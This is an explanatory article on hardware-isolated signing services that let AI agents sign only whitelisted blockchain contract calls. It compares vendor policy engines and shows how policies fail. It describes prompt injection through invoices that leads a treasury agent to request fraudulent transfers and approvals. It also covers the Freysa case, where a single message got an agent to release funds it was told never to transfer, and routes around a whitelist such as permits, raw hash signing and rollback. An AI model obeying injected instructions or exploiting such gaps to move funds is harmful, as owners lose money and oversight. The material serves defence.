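# Enclave-held signing keys for AI agents, restricted to whitelisted contract functions

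## Why give an AI agent a signing key that can sign only certain calls?

An enclave-held signing key with a function whitelist lets an AI agent act on a blockchain without full control of the account it acts for. The agent, a program driven by a language model, chooses actions and requests them. A separate program, isolated by hardware from the rest of the machine, holds the signing key and signs a request only if the request calls a listed function of a listed contract. Several wallet companies launched products for agents in 2026 that work at least partly this way.

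### Keys, transactions and signatures

A blockchain such as Ethereum is a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep in agreement. An ordinary account on it is controlled by whoever holds its private key, a very large random number from which wallet software derives a public key and then the account's address. Other addresses belong to contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. A contract keeps its own records and runs when somebody calls one of its functions. The holder of an account acts on the ledger by sending the network a short message called a transaction. It contains a destination, an amount of the chain's own currency, a serial number that prevents anyone from replaying it, and a field of bytes called calldata. When the destination is a contract, the calldata specifies which function to run and with what arguments.

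A business would usually want to pay in something steadier than the chain's own currency. USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and redeems at one US dollar, is a contract that records each holder's balance. To pay a supplier 500 USDC, the payer sends the USDC contract a transaction with an amount of zero. The supplier's address and the 500 appear only in the calldata, as arguments to a function named `transfer`. A rule that checks only the destination therefore can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief, which is the main reason to check functions and arguments.

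Software computes a signature, which is a string of bytes, from the private key and the transaction. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, and changing one byte of the transaction invalidates it. Anyone with the public key can verify it. The network's computers check the signature, the serial number and whether the account can pay, then run the call without any information about how the request came about.

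A signature proves only that a particular key signed particular bytes. It is not evidence that the agent read a genuine invoice, reasoned sensibly about it or did what its owner wanted. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats this as a problem of delegation. Once software can initiate payments, a market needs a way to establish who authorised each one and what mandate constrained it, and proof that an account had authority doesn't show that every step stayed within the mandate. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) likewise separates identity from intent, and proposes a wallet contract that checks both before it releases money. Even that contract can check a payment only against what the owner wrote down beforehand, not against what the owner would want on seeing the particular invoice.

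This would matter less if transactions could easily be reversed. Once a transaction is final, reversing it would mean breaking the agreement on which the ledger rests. A payer can replace a transaction that is still pending, a recipient may choose to return the money, and Circle can freeze USDC at an address, but a victim can't count on any of these to undo a transfer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts this with an ordinary web service such as a weather feed, where a mistaken call does little harm and the operator issues access keys of limited scope. A blockchain key is what the survey calls a "bearer asset", which means that whoever possesses it has full authority and nobody can revoke it.

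### Where the key can sit

The simplest arrangement puts the key in the agent's own memory or in a file the agent can read. MetaMask, which makes a widely used crypto wallet, still offers something close to this. *Architecture*, part of the documentation for MetaMask's Agent Wallet, describes a mode in which the user supplies a seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys, through an environment variable on the user's own machine. An agent that can run commands on that machine can probably read the phrase too. Anyone who gets the agent to print the phrase, or who plants a malicious software package on the same machine, then has a copy. The owner cannot cancel a copied key and can only try to move the assets to a new account before the thief does.

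A signing service protects the key from being copied by keeping it on a separate machine from the agent. The agent sends each transaction to the service with its own credential, and the service returns a signature. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* gives a hardware security module (a device built to use keys without revealing them) or a software vault as the minimum an agent should have. If the credential leaks, the owner can cancel it and keep the account.

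But if the service signs whatever it receives, an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need the key, because the agent will request the signature for him. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a component with real authority that someone without that authority induces to act. Agents are unusually vulnerable to this because they may treat text in an invoice or on a web page as an instruction, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) largely agrees. It rates a signer in the agent's environment and a secret there that commands a protected signer elsewhere as "equally secure", and attributes the gain to the policy engine that the protected signer makes possible. MetaMask seems right on the main point, though this slightly understates the value of the signing service, since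 an owner can cancel that secret but not a key.

The remaining option is a service that checks each transaction against a policy, then signs or refuses it. The core of the policy is a whitelist of permitted calls. MetaMask's design also limits spending per transaction and per day, the chains that can be used, and the frequency of requests, and it requires a second approval from a human for unusual activity. The whitelist check can be ordinary code with no language model in it, so the wording of a request can't get an unlisted call approved.

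An agent's instructions don't guarantee that it will refuse a forbidden transfer. Turnkey, a company that sells signers of this kind, describes the case of Freysa, an agent that in November 2024 controlled a prize pool of 13.19 ETH (about $47,000) under one instruction, never to transfer it. After 481 failed attempts, a single message got it to release the pool. Freysa was a game that players won by getting the money out, but the prohibition existed only as text given to a model. A signer with no transfer on its whitelist would have refused to sign, even when the agent tried to release the money.

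A whitelist makes the agent less flexible, because it cannot use a new exchange or pay a new supplier until somebody adds the entry. It also doesn't prevent mistakes within the list, such as paying the wrong listed supplier or paying the right one twice. A signature from such a key carries slightly more information than an ordinary one, because it shows that the call met the policy in force at the time. This is true only if the signer worked as designed and no other copy of the key exists.

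### Enclaves and hostile hosts

A policy check on an ordinary server protects the key from the agent, but not from the server's administrators or anyone who breaks in. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, and an enclave is one program isolated this way. If the key and the policy check are in the same enclave and the isolation holds, only the program that applies the policy can use the key. The vendor Turnkey runs its policy engine in Amazon's TEE, AWS Nitro Enclaves, and claims that even administrators and the cloud provider cannot read the memory or tamper with the code. Amazon designs the isolation, so the customer still has to trust Amazon to have built it well and honestly.

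The enclave runs inside an ordinary machine, called the host, which designers assume is hostile. In MetaMask's reference design, the enclave has no outside network connection or persistent storage, so the host carries every message in and out, and a database outside the enclave stores the encrypted account key. A hostile host can therefore delay or drop requests or switch the signer off, but it should not be able to read the key, alter the policy check or obtain a signature that the policy forbids. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program holds the key. The hardware maker or cloud operator signs a statement of the hash of the enclave's code and configuration.

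### A treasury agent and the parties around it

Suppose a company keeps its working funds in USDC in one Ethereum account. An agent reads invoices as they arrive by email and pays listed suppliers. It also occasionally uses a single exchange contract to swap some USDC for ether, the chain's own currency, which the account needs for network fees. The whitelist has to contain the exchange's swap function and the USDC contract's `transfer` function, with the recipient limited to the supplier list and the amount capped. It also needs the USDC contract's `approve` function, which is easy to forget. The exchange cannot take USDC from the account until the account has called `approve`, which names a spender and an amount that the spender may withdraw. The whitelist should permit only the exchange as the spender.

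Quite a few people and firms can affect what happens to this company's money:

- The owner is the company itself. Gong notes that the legal principal remains a human or an institution, however much of the operation passes to software.
- The agent requests signatures. It holds a credential for the signer and never the key.
- The policy administrator is whoever can change the whitelist, here perhaps the finance director together with an engineer.
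- The enclave operator runs the signer and its host. This is usually a wallet company.
- The hardware maker builds the TEE and vouches for it in attestation. Intel and AMD do this for their processors, and Amazon for Nitro.
- The contract developer writes the code behind a listed address: Circle for USDC, and another team for the exchange. The whitelist names functions, and these developers decide what the functions do.

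One party may fill several of these roles. In Turnkey's *End-User Delegated Agent Signing*, the end user owns the wallet and writes the policies, while the agent starts with no permissions. A company that ran its own enclave would be owner, administrator and operator at once. The agent should never be its own policy administrator, because a list of allowed calls does not limit an agent that can edit it.

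### Signers on the market in 2026

Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. The Paypers reported that the keys sit in TEEs, separate from the prompts of the agent's language model, and that owners can cap spending. MetaMask followed with an early-access release on June 8, according to The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026), and an official launch on August 10, according to iProUP's *MetaMask lanzó una billetera cripto que permite a la IA operar* (2026). Launches are weak evidence of use. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes a Coinbase figure of 50 million transactions, but that figure is for x402, a protocol for payments between machines, and doesn't measure how many agents sign under a policy.

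The rules described in the vendors' documents also differ a good deal in what they can examine. Coinbase's product page, *Agentic Wallets*, mentions no rules about functions, but its *Policy Engine*, which covers developer wallets more generally, is part of a system that has them. Circle also sells agent wallets, but their rules can check only the contract's address, not which function is called.

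| Product | Limits in the vendor's documents | Rules at function level |
|---|---|---|
| Turnkey agent wallets | Contract, function, recipient, chain, value | Yes |
| Coinbase developer wallets | Address, network, value, function and arguments | Yes |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Caps per session and per transaction, risk screening | None on the product page |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet, Guard Mode | Networks, addresses, token recipients, outflow over 24 hours | None among the listed guardrails |
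| Circle agent wallets | Transfer limits, contract addresses, recipients | None; rules match the contract called |

Turnkey's documentation describes the closest match to the strict form of this arrangement. One of its sample rules lets an agent sign a transaction only if it goes to the router contract of Uniswap, a large exchange, its calldata begins with the identifier of one specific function, and it is on Ethereum's main network. This rule is nearly the same as the treasury agent's entry for swaps.

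Coinbase has a sample policy close to the payment entry. It permits `transfer` calls to the USDC contract on Base, Coinbase's own network, up to 10,000 USDC per call. Coinbase states that its engine rejects any request that matches no rule. But the sample doesn't restrict the recipient, so an agent under this policy as written could send all the account's USDC to a stranger, 10,000 USDC at a time. Coinbase also lists an operation that signs a bare hash, with the remark "no criteria". A transaction can't be read from its hash, so permitting that operation effectively removes the whitelist.

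Circle's wallets would leave the treasury company with a different security gap. The company must allowlist the USDC contract for the swap's approval step to work. Circle warns that this permits approvals to any spender unless a separate recipient rule restricts them.

In its 2025 design, MetaMask described allowlisted "contracts, methods, and tokens", but the guardrails it documents for the product don't include methods (functions). Guard Mode, the default, pauses any transaction outside the policy until the user approves it, while the optional Beast Mode has no allowlists. According to Blockhead (2026), users can also export their keys at any time. Many users will want this option in case MetaMask fails or shuts them out. But an exported key can sign anything, so the policy's protection then depends on who can trigger an export and where the copy goes.

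Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, took a different approach in July 2026 with its Agent Stack, which lets an agent read balances and draft transactions by itself but requires a person to confirm any sensitive action on a physical device, according to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026). At the treasury company, someone would have to press a button for every invoice, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

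## How does a function-selector whitelist judge a transaction?

A signer with a function-selector whitelist compares a few fields of each proposed transaction with a list of entries, and signs only if an entry matches all of them. Most of the fields are simple numbers. Calldata is harder to check because it encodes the function and its arguments, which the signer has to decode the same way the contract will.

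### From a function's name to four bytes

Calldata starts with the function selector, four bytes that identify the function in place of its name. Most Ethereum contracts are written in Solidity, whose *Contract ABI Specification* defines how to compute the selector from the function's "signature". Here, "signature" means the function's name followed by its argument types in brackets, and is unrelated to signing keys. For example, the function that pays out a token has the signature `transfer(address,uint256)` because it takes an address, then a whole number of up to 256 bits.

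To derive the selector, a program runs those 25 characters through Keccak-256, a hash function that turns any input into 32 random-looking bytes, and keeps the first four. The result is `0xa9059cbb`, where `0x` marks hexadecimal notation and each pair of digits after it is one byte. Adding a space after the comma or writing `uint` instead of `uint256` produces an unrelated selector. The hash input doesn't include the argument names, the contract's address or the code that the function runs. Four bytes allow only about 4.3 billion selectors, so unrelated functions can share one.

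The arguments come next. Zeros pad each simple argument to 32 bytes. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so when the treasury agent pays a supplier 250 USDC, the amount is 250,000,000, or `0x0ee6b280`. The calldata for this payment is 68 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `a9059cbb` | Selector of `transfer(address,uint256)` |
| 4–15 | 12 bytes of zeros | Padding |
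| 16–35 | The supplier's 20-byte address | Recipient |
| 36–63 | 28 bytes of zeros | Padding |
| 64–67 | `0ee6b280` | 250,000,000 units, or 250 USDC |

The transaction specifies the token and the chain in other fields, not in these bytes. Many tokens divide their unit into 10^18 parts instead of a million, so the same 68 bytes sent to one of those would transfer a quarter of a billionth of a token. An amount limit therefore makes sense only for a particular token contract.

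### The policy as a yes-or-no function

The policy can be a function of six inputs that returns one of two answers:

```
policy(chain, target, selector, arguments, value, type):
    for each entry on the whitelist:
        if  chain     = the entry's chain
        and target    = the entry's contract address
        and selector  = the entry's selector
        and arguments satisfy the entry's limits
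        and value    <= the entry's maximum
        and type      is one that the entry permits
        then SIGN
    otherwise REFUSE
```

The chain matters because the same key controls the same address on every Ethereum-compatible chain, but a contract address may hold different code on each one. According to Coinbase's March 2026 documentation, its network conditions apply when the service signs and sends a transaction, but not when it only signs one and returns it. A company that works on a single chain would therefore do better to block the sign-only operation.

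Value, the amount of the chain's own currency sent with the call, should be zero in all the treasury's entries.

A transaction's type is its format. Ethereum has several types, including type 4, which can contain authorisations that make ordinary accounts run a contract's code. Turnkey's policy engine cannot examine these authorisations, so Turnkey gives a sample rule that denies all type 4 transactions. The rule is more a precaution than a fix for a known vulnerability, because signing a type 4 transaction doesn't give away control of the signer's own account. Each authorisation needs a separate signature in a different format. Those signatures are made outside any transaction, so they need their own rules.

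Refusal has to be the default, because an attacker can get around a list of forbidden contracts by deploying a new one. Turnkey gives this reason in its advice on the authorisations.

### Four requests under three policies

The treasury's whitelist covers `transfer`, `approve` and the exchange's swap function. The company could restrict calls by selector alone, by selector and contract address, or by selector, contract address and arguments. Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in an invoice, and the agent requests one genuine payment and three fraudulent ones.

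| Request | Selector only | Selector and contract | Selector, contract and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer` 250 USDC to a listed supplier | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| Send 2 ether to the attacker's own account, with the bytes of a `transfer` call attached | Signs | Refuses | Refuses |
| `transfer` 40,000 USDC to the attacker | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
| `approve` the attacker to withdraw unlimited USDC | Signs | Signs | Refuses |

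The first policy blocks almost no harmful transactions. It would refuse a plain payment of ether, which has empty calldata and so no selector, but the attacker can attach a whitelisted selector to the payment. An ordinary account has no code to run, so the network delivers the ether and ignores the calldata. The selector also doesn't identify the token. Every token that follows Ethereum's common standard has a `transfer` function with the selector `0xa9059cbb`, so the policy would also allow transfers of any other token in the account. And anyone can deploy a contract whose `transfer` function does something else.

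Adding the contract's address fixes this, because the bytes now go to known code. That may be enough for some functions, such as one that only collects the account's own interest and has no argument that could redirect the money. It's nearly useless for USDC, because the recipient and the spender are both arguments. A sample policy in Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* checks only the contract's address and `0xa9059cbb`, so it would allow the 40,000 USDC transfer.

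Limiting the arguments to listed suppliers, a maximum amount and the exchange as sole spender blocks all three bad requests. A second copy of the genuine payment still passes, because it differs from the first only in its serial number. The function above keeps no record of past transactions, so it can't cap total spending over a day.

A policy can easily limit the wrong amount. Coinbase's sample "transaction limit" accepts any transaction with a value of 2 ether or less. USDC transfers send no ether, so this rule on its own would let the agent send the entire USDC balance to anyone. Coinbase also offers a condition on the dollar value of all the assets a transaction transfers or exposes, tokens included, which is much closer to what most people would mean by a transaction limit.

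The other mistake is in the units. Coinbase describes its sample USDC policy as a limit of 10,000 tokens, but the number in the rule is 10000. The engine presumably counts in each token's smallest unit, because another Coinbase sample writes 1,000 tokens as a 1 followed by 21 zeros. For USDC that unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the sample would let an agent send a stranger only one cent per call. This error sets the cap too low, which is safe, but copying a one-token limit from an 18-decimal token into a USDC rule would set the cap at a trillion dollars.

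### Reading the arguments

According to Solidity's specification, the call encoding is "not self describing" and requires a schema to decode. The 68 bytes above don't indicate which of them hold the recipient, so the policy engine has to get that information from another source.

The usual source is the contract's published interface, or ABI, a file that lists each function with the names and types of its arguments. Turnkey's *Smart contract interfaces* describes how a customer uploads this file for a particular contract address. Policies can then refer to a function by name or selector, and to its arguments by name. The example uses WETH, a token that represents ether, whose `transfer` function takes `dst` (the destination) and `wad` (the amount). The sample rule requires `wad` to be less than one ether and `dst` to be one specific address.

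This is much easier to check by eye than a string of bytes, but the sample specifies only two argument names, `dst` and `wad`, without a contract or function. The rule would therefore also admit WETH's `transferFrom` function, which has arguments with those names and moves tokens out of an account that has approved the caller. Adding the function's name wouldn't always identify it, since a contract can have two functions with the same name and different argument types. The selector distinguishes them, so a careful entry would specify the contract, the selector and the named arguments.

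A policy can instead read fixed ranges of the calldata. In Turnkey's language, `eth.tx.data[0..10]` is the first ten characters, made up of `0x` and the selector's eight digits. The recipient in a `transfer` call is `eth.tx.data[34..74]`. Turnkey calls this "a fallback" for contracts with no available interface. It says named arguments are more readable, less prone to error and "won't silently break if the contract encoding changes".

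Reading arguments at raw offsets is riskier when an argument has variable length, such as a list of recipients. The encoding then puts a pointer in the argument's usual place and the list further along. Compilers produce a standard layout, but a contract will generally follow a pointer to any valid position. An attacker could put a list of genuine suppliers where the rule expects it, set the pointer to a second list containing his own addresses, and have the contract pay those instead. A decoder that follows the pointer reads the same list as the contract. For `transfer`, which has two arguments of fixed length, the main danger is that someone miscounts the bytes.

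Rules that refer to arguments by name work correctly only if the uploaded interface file names those arguments correctly. The selector doesn't include argument names, so if the file swapped two of them, a transaction would still decode without error, and the policy would apply one argument's limit to the other. Anyone who can upload or replace interface files can in effect rewrite the rules that use them.

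### Lists and batched calls

Some functions take a list as an argument. For example, the treasury might save fees by paying thirty suppliers at once through a multi-send contract, and the policy then has to check every element. Turnkey's policy language has three operators for lists: `count()` returns the number of elements, `all()` requires every element to meet a condition, and `any()` requires at least one to meet it.

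A rule that permits a batch should almost always use `all()`, which requires every entry to meet the condition. Suppose a batch pays 50 USDC to a supplier and 90,000 USDC to an attacker. A rule that uses `any()` to require an amount below 100 USDC would approve the batch, because the small payment satisfies it. An earlier version of Turnkey's examples used `any()` in a policy meant to allow only token permissions below 100 USDC. The newer version recommends `all()`, and Turnkey now warns that one small entry satisfies `any()` even if another has no limit. Another of Turnkey's samples checks only the first entry, which fails in the same way when the attacker's entry is second.

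`any()` is useful in a rule that forbids something. For example, a policy should deny a batch if any recipient is on a blocklist. If the policy used `all()` instead, an attacker could get a batch past it by including one recipient that isn't on the blocklist.

Even `all()` limits each element, not the sum. If each payment in a batch can be up to 5,000 USDC and the batch can have any length, one signature can release the whole balance to listed suppliers. Limiting the batch to ten payments caps its total at 50,000 USDC. Multi-send contracts commonly take the amounts as a second list, and Turnkey's sample for such a contract checks only the recipients.

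The function `executeBatch` takes another kind of batch, a list of complete calls that each have a target address, a value and calldata. Turnkey's strictest sample policy allows at most two calls, all to one listed contract and all with zero value. But it doesn't check the calldata, so the inner calls can use any function of that contract. If the contract were USDC, the policy would have most of the weaknesses of one that checks only addresses. Policy writers also have to refer to the fields by position (`call[0]` for the target, `call[1]` for the value) because the engine doesn't yet support their names here.

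Coinbase's function conditions were more limited, with documented support in June 2026 only for simple types such as numbers, addresses and text. A Coinbase policy could therefore permit a multi-send function but not check its list of recipients, so the treasury company would have to leave the function off its whitelist and pay suppliers one at a time.

### How rules combine

A real policy has several rules, and two vendors can judge the same transaction differently under what looks like the same set. Under either vendor's policy, a transaction must meet every condition in a rule to satisfy it, and each separate permissive rule adds to what the policy allows. In a Coinbase example, one rule accepts any transaction to an allowlisted address and another accepts any transaction of up to 2 ether. Together they allow payments of any size to the allowlist and payments of up to 2 ether to anyone,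 though they are easy to misread as a 2-ether limit on payments to the allowlist. That limit requires both conditions in the same rule.

According to Turnkey's *Policy overview*, the engine evaluates every policy on each request. It approves the request if at least one applicable policy has the effect "allow" and none has the effect "deny". Otherwise, it refuses. The order of the policies doesn't matter. Joint requests from the root quorum, the group of top-level administrators, bypass the policies entirely, so the agent's credential must never be able to form a quorum.

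Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", but within a single condition, Turnkey's engine gives them equal precedence and works from left to right. Suppose a policy denies transactions where "the target is A, or the target is B and the value is above zero". Whoever wrote it probably meant to block every call to A. The engine instead evaluates the condition as "the target is A or B, and the value is above zero", so it doesn't block zero-value calls to A, which include nearly all token calls. Parentheses fix the problem. The same mistake in an allow policy would only refuse some legitimate transactions, which somebody would soon notice.

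Errors affect allow and deny policies differently, too. If a condition refers to a field that the request doesn't have, Turnkey's engine skips the whole policy, even if another clause would have decided the result. Skipping an allow policy is safe because it can't permit anything, but skipping a deny policy may let another policy allow the request. Large numbers may cause this kind of error. Turnkey's integers have 128 bits and Ethereum's have up to 256, and an "unlimited" approval is conventionally the largest 256-bit number. Turnkey says that policy conditions can't use numbers of that size, but doesn't say what happens when a transaction contains one. If that causes an error, the engine would skip a rule that denies huge approvals whenever the approval was unlimited. It's safer to use an allow rule with a low cap and not rely on deny rules for anything essential.

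Coinbase changed how it resolves conflicts between rules in 2026. In June, its engine checked rules in order and applied the first match. Now a matching reject rule blocks the transaction wherever it appears in the policy, as at Turnkey. Suppose the treasury's first rule accepts payments to listed suppliers, and the finance director adds a rule at the end to reject payments to one supplier whose account a thief has taken over. Under the June method, the new rule has no effect unless he moves it above the accept rule. Under the current method, it works in either position. According to Coinbase's change log, the new method affects policies in which an accept rule precedes an overlapping reject rule. Some customers' transactions may have started to fail as a result.

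A Coinbase account can have two policies, one for the whole project and one for the account. If any rule in the project's policy matches a transaction, that policy takes precedence, so an account-level rejection cannot override a project-level acceptance. If an engineer had accepted all small USDC transfers for the whole project, the finance director's block on the treasury account would not stop those transfers. Broad prohibitions therefore belong in the project's policy and permissions in the account's.

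The default rejection also covers fewer requests than it did. In its June documentation, Coinbase said it would reject any request that no rule matched. According to the current version, Coinbase rejects an unmatched request only if some rule covers that type of operation, and otherwise accepts it. Signing a transaction, signing a message and signing a bare hash are separate operations, so a policy with rules only for transactions would therefore let the agent sign bare hashes. The treasury company needs an explicit reject rule for each operation that the agent should never use.

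| Situation | Turnkey | Coinbase, June 2026 | Coinbase, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accept rule, then matching reject rule | Refuses | Signs | Refuses |
| Matching reject rule, then matching accept rule | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Project policy accepts, account policy rejects | Refuses; all policies count together | Signs | Signs |
| Policy exists, but no rule covers the operation | Refuses | Refuses | Signs |

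Rule order also matters in other products. Fireblocks sells custody software to institutions, and its *Configure Policies* shows a sequence of rules that allow a transfer, block it or require further approval. The most permissive rule comes last and applies to transfers that match none of the earlier ones. Moving it to the top would presumably disable the rest. Chainlink's *Policy Ordering and Composition* covers a system that keeps a separate chain of policies for each function of each contract, and recommends putting restrictive checks first. The system adds a new policy to the end of the chain unless the user chooses another position, so an administrator in a hurry could easily repeat the finance director's mistake.

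Whether a request is allowed depends heavily on the details of how the policy is evaluated, so it makes sense to test a policy with requests it should refuse. Coinbase has a tool that shows how a customer's policies would treat an operation without signing it. The treasury company could run its four requests through this tool whenever someone edits the policy or the vendor changes how the rules combine.

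## How does the enclave hold the key and apply the policy to every request?

A well-written policy protects an account only if the signer applies it to every request and signs exactly the bytes it checked. Turnkey (2025) describes in unusual detail how one product does this. Several enclaves divide the work, and the design treats everything between them as hostile, including the company's own database and administrators. The vendor wrote this description, so it is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of how the running system behaves.

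### From the agent's request to a signature

Suppose the treasury agent wants to pay a supplier 250 USDC. It builds the unsigned transaction, adds the company's identifier and the current time, and signs the whole request with a credential key. This key proves who sent the request but controls no money. If anyone changes the recipient in transit, the agent's signature no longer verifies.

The request goes to the coordinator, an ordinary program outside the enclaves. The coordinator looks up the company's record, which contains its users and their public keys, its policies and its encrypted wallet keys. Enclaves in this design can't call each other, so the coordinator calls them one at a time and carries each result to the next:

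1. The parser enclave decodes the unsigned transaction and signs a list of what it found, such as the chain, the contract and the arguments.
2. The policy engine enclave looks for the public key behind the request's signature in the company's record, which identifies the agent. It checks the time, evaluates the policies against the parser's list and returns a signed ruling. The ruling contains the decision, the request, the time and a hash of the record.
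3. The signer enclave checks the ruling and the record. If the ruling allows the request, it decrypts the key, signs the transaction, discards the key and returns the signature.

A fourth enclave, the notarizer, signs the company's record after each change that the policy engine approves. The other enclaves reject a record without the notarizer's signature. Otherwise a database administrator could add his own public key to the company's users, or delete its policies.

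The policy engine rejects any request more than an hour old. It reads the time from Amazon's hardware because the host could lie about it. Within that hour, a hostile host could submit the payment request twice, but only one payment would go through. The agent supplied a complete transaction, including its serial number, so both signatures would be on the same transaction, and the network accepts each serial number only once. If the service chose the serial number, the second copy could become a second payment, so the service would need another way to detect duplicates. The host could also hold back a swap request for fifty minutes and submit it after the price has moved against the company.

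According to Turnkey's policy documentation, users can create further credentials for themselves unless a policy denies it. A thief with the agent's credential could therefore add a second one and keep access after the treasury company cancelled the first. The company should deny the agent permission to create credentials.

### Separate enclaves on a hostile host

Each type of enclave has its own key pair, which Turnkey calls a quorum key, and uses it to sign its results. The enclaves that rely on those results have the matching public key in their configuration. The signer accepts a ruling only if it was signed with the policy engine's key, so a program on the host impersonating the policy engine would fail the check. According to an AWS blog post co-written by Turnkey's technology chief, each enclave receives these public keys at start-up as part of the configuration that attestation covers.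 The host therefore can't substitute its own public key unnoticed.

Signatures don't stop the host from combining genuine messages that don't belong together. For example, it might send the signer another customer's favourable ruling with the treasury company's encrypted key. Each message therefore has to identify what it refers to. In Turnkey's design, the ruling identifies the company and contains the transaction, which the signer takes from the ruling and not from the coordinator. The notarizer also rejects a newly generated key if the signer made it for a different ruling.

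The security consultancy Trail of Bits (2025) lists "improving enclave-to-enclave verification" among its work for Turnkey. The source is a promotional case study, not an audit report. It shows that outside specialists examined this part of the system and found something to improve, but not how serious the problems were.

The split keeps wallet keys away from the parser, which is the most exposed code. The parser has to decode whatever bytes an attacker can get the agent to submit, so it's a likely place for a bug. Separation makes the keys harder to steal, but a parser bug could still lose money. If the parser reported the wrong recipient, the policy engine would approve the payment on false information and the signer would sign it.

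### Generating and storing the key

The signer enclave generates the key itself, so initially no copy exists elsewhere. AWS describes how the enclave gets random bits from the Nitro hardware. Taking them from the host would be unsafe, because a hostile host could record the bits it supplied and compute the same key.

The random bits become a seed, and the signer derives each account's key from it. It follows two public standards, BIP-32 and BIP-44, which describe each key by a path such as `m/44'/60'/0'/0/0`. The 60 stands for Ethereum, and changing the last number gives another address. At each step, the software hashes the current key with the next number in the path. The same seed and path always produce the same key, so the signer can discard an account's key after each signature and derive it again when needed. One seed can serve a virtually unlimited number of accounts, but anyone who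 obtained it would control all of them. A company that keeps large reserves as well as a treasury account for an agent should probably use a separate seed for each.

The signer encrypts the seed with a key derived from its quorum key before the seed leaves the enclave. The notarizer adds the ciphertext to the company's record, and the host stores it in its main and backup databases. Someone who steals a database gets nothing usable without the quorum key. Turnkey's operators each hold a share of the quorum key, and an enclave can start only after enough of them supply their shares. Turnkey says the complete key never exists outside an enclave, although enough dishonest operators could presumably combine their shares elsewhere.

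MetaMask's reference design for server wallets is much weaker here. It encrypts the stored account key with the agent's credential key. To export the account key, the enclave returns this ciphertext and the client decrypts it with the credential. If the description is literal, anyone with the agent's credential and a copy of the database could recover the account key without the enclave and sign transactions the policy forbids. MetaMask may have simplified the description, but anyone who builds from it should make sure that only the enclave can decrypt the stored key.

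### The bytes signed must be the bytes parsed

The policy has no effect if an attacker can get one transaction checked and another signed. An Ethereum signature covers a 32-byte hash of the transaction. If a signer accepted a description for the policy check and a separate hash to sign, a manipulated agent could describe a 250 USDC payment to a supplier and attach the hash of a 40,000 USDC transfer to the attacker.

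The wallet company Magic has an interface that takes these two inputs. Magic says its service checks the hash against the transaction fields and rejects a mismatch, which closes the gap for transactions. For `personal_sign`, a method that many websites use for logins, the caller has to supply only the method's name and a hash. Unless the service has another check, an agent with permission to sign login messages could submit a transaction's hash as a `personal_sign` request.

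Turnkey's transaction-signing operation avoids the problem by taking the unsigned transaction as input. The policy engine must still verify that the parser's list of fields describes this transaction and not an earlier, harmless one. Turnkey lists a proof that a particular transaction produced a particular set of fields, which suggests that the parser signs the transaction and its fields together.

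Turnkey's engine tries to parse any single message as an authorisation to attach contract code to an account, whatever format the request declares. A rule that permits authorisations must therefore check the declared format too. Otherwise it could also permit a different kind of message whose address, chain number and serial number fields happen to have the same names. Turnkey gives the example of a token permit, a signed message that lets a named spender withdraw the signer's tokens.

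### There must be no other route to the key

Permits can also bypass a transaction whitelist. The treasury's policy lets the agent call `approve` only for the exchange, but USDC also accepts permits, and a permit for the attacker has the same effect as an `approve` call. The attacker submits the permit in his own transaction, so the signer never receives a call that it could refuse. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a guard that simulates an agent's transactions before they are signed, and says that the guard doesn't cover permits. The treasury's policy has to refuse typed messages such as permits, or check their contents with separate rules.

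Raw-payload signing, which includes signing a bare hash, bypasses the policy more broadly. Turnkey warns that if a key can sign arbitrary hexadecimal payloads, no policy can stop it from signing an authorisation to attach code to the account. Anyone who obtains this authorisation can submit it from any account, and if the attached code doesn't check who calls it, anyone can then take the funds. A single authorisation can be valid on every Ethereum-compatible chain, and one with a future serial number stays usable until the account has passed that number.

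Turnkey recommends a separate key for applications that need raw signing. This is inconvenient because the ordinary message-signing function in its add-ons for the viem and ethers libraries uses raw payloads. Fireblocks also calls raw signing insecure and leaves it off by default for production customers. Even after Fireblocks enables it, the customer's policies reject every raw request until someone adds a rule allowing them.

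The policy can't restrict signing with an exported copy of a key, so the agent must not have permission to export one. When a user exports a wallet key from Turnkey, the user creates a one-time encryption key and the signer encrypts the wallet key to it, so the host can't read the wallet key in transit. An imported key may also be used outside the policy, because the enclave can't detect whether another copy exists. The treasury company should have the enclave generate a new key, then move its funds to the new account.

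A second application, such as a recovery tool, an old version of the signer or a service built for another team, can create a way around the policy if it can decrypt the same seed or request signatures under different rules. Ghosh's wallet contract, for example, has an unguarded `execute` function as well as the one that enforces his checks. An agent with the signing key could call the unguarded function directly, so his guarantee holds only if the guard alone has the key.

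### Old policies with valid signatures

A Nitro enclave stores nothing permanently, so it has to get the policy from the host. The notarizer's signature stops the host from inventing a policy but not from supplying an old one. For example, if the finance director removes a supplier whose account a thief has taken over, a hostile host can supply yesterday's record, which still lists the supplier and has a genuine signature.

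Security researchers call this a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program in a TEE that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly crashing the program, restoring the disk to its state before the last guess and restarting the program. The program can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. A daily spending limit fails in the same way if the host can restore an earlier total from that day.

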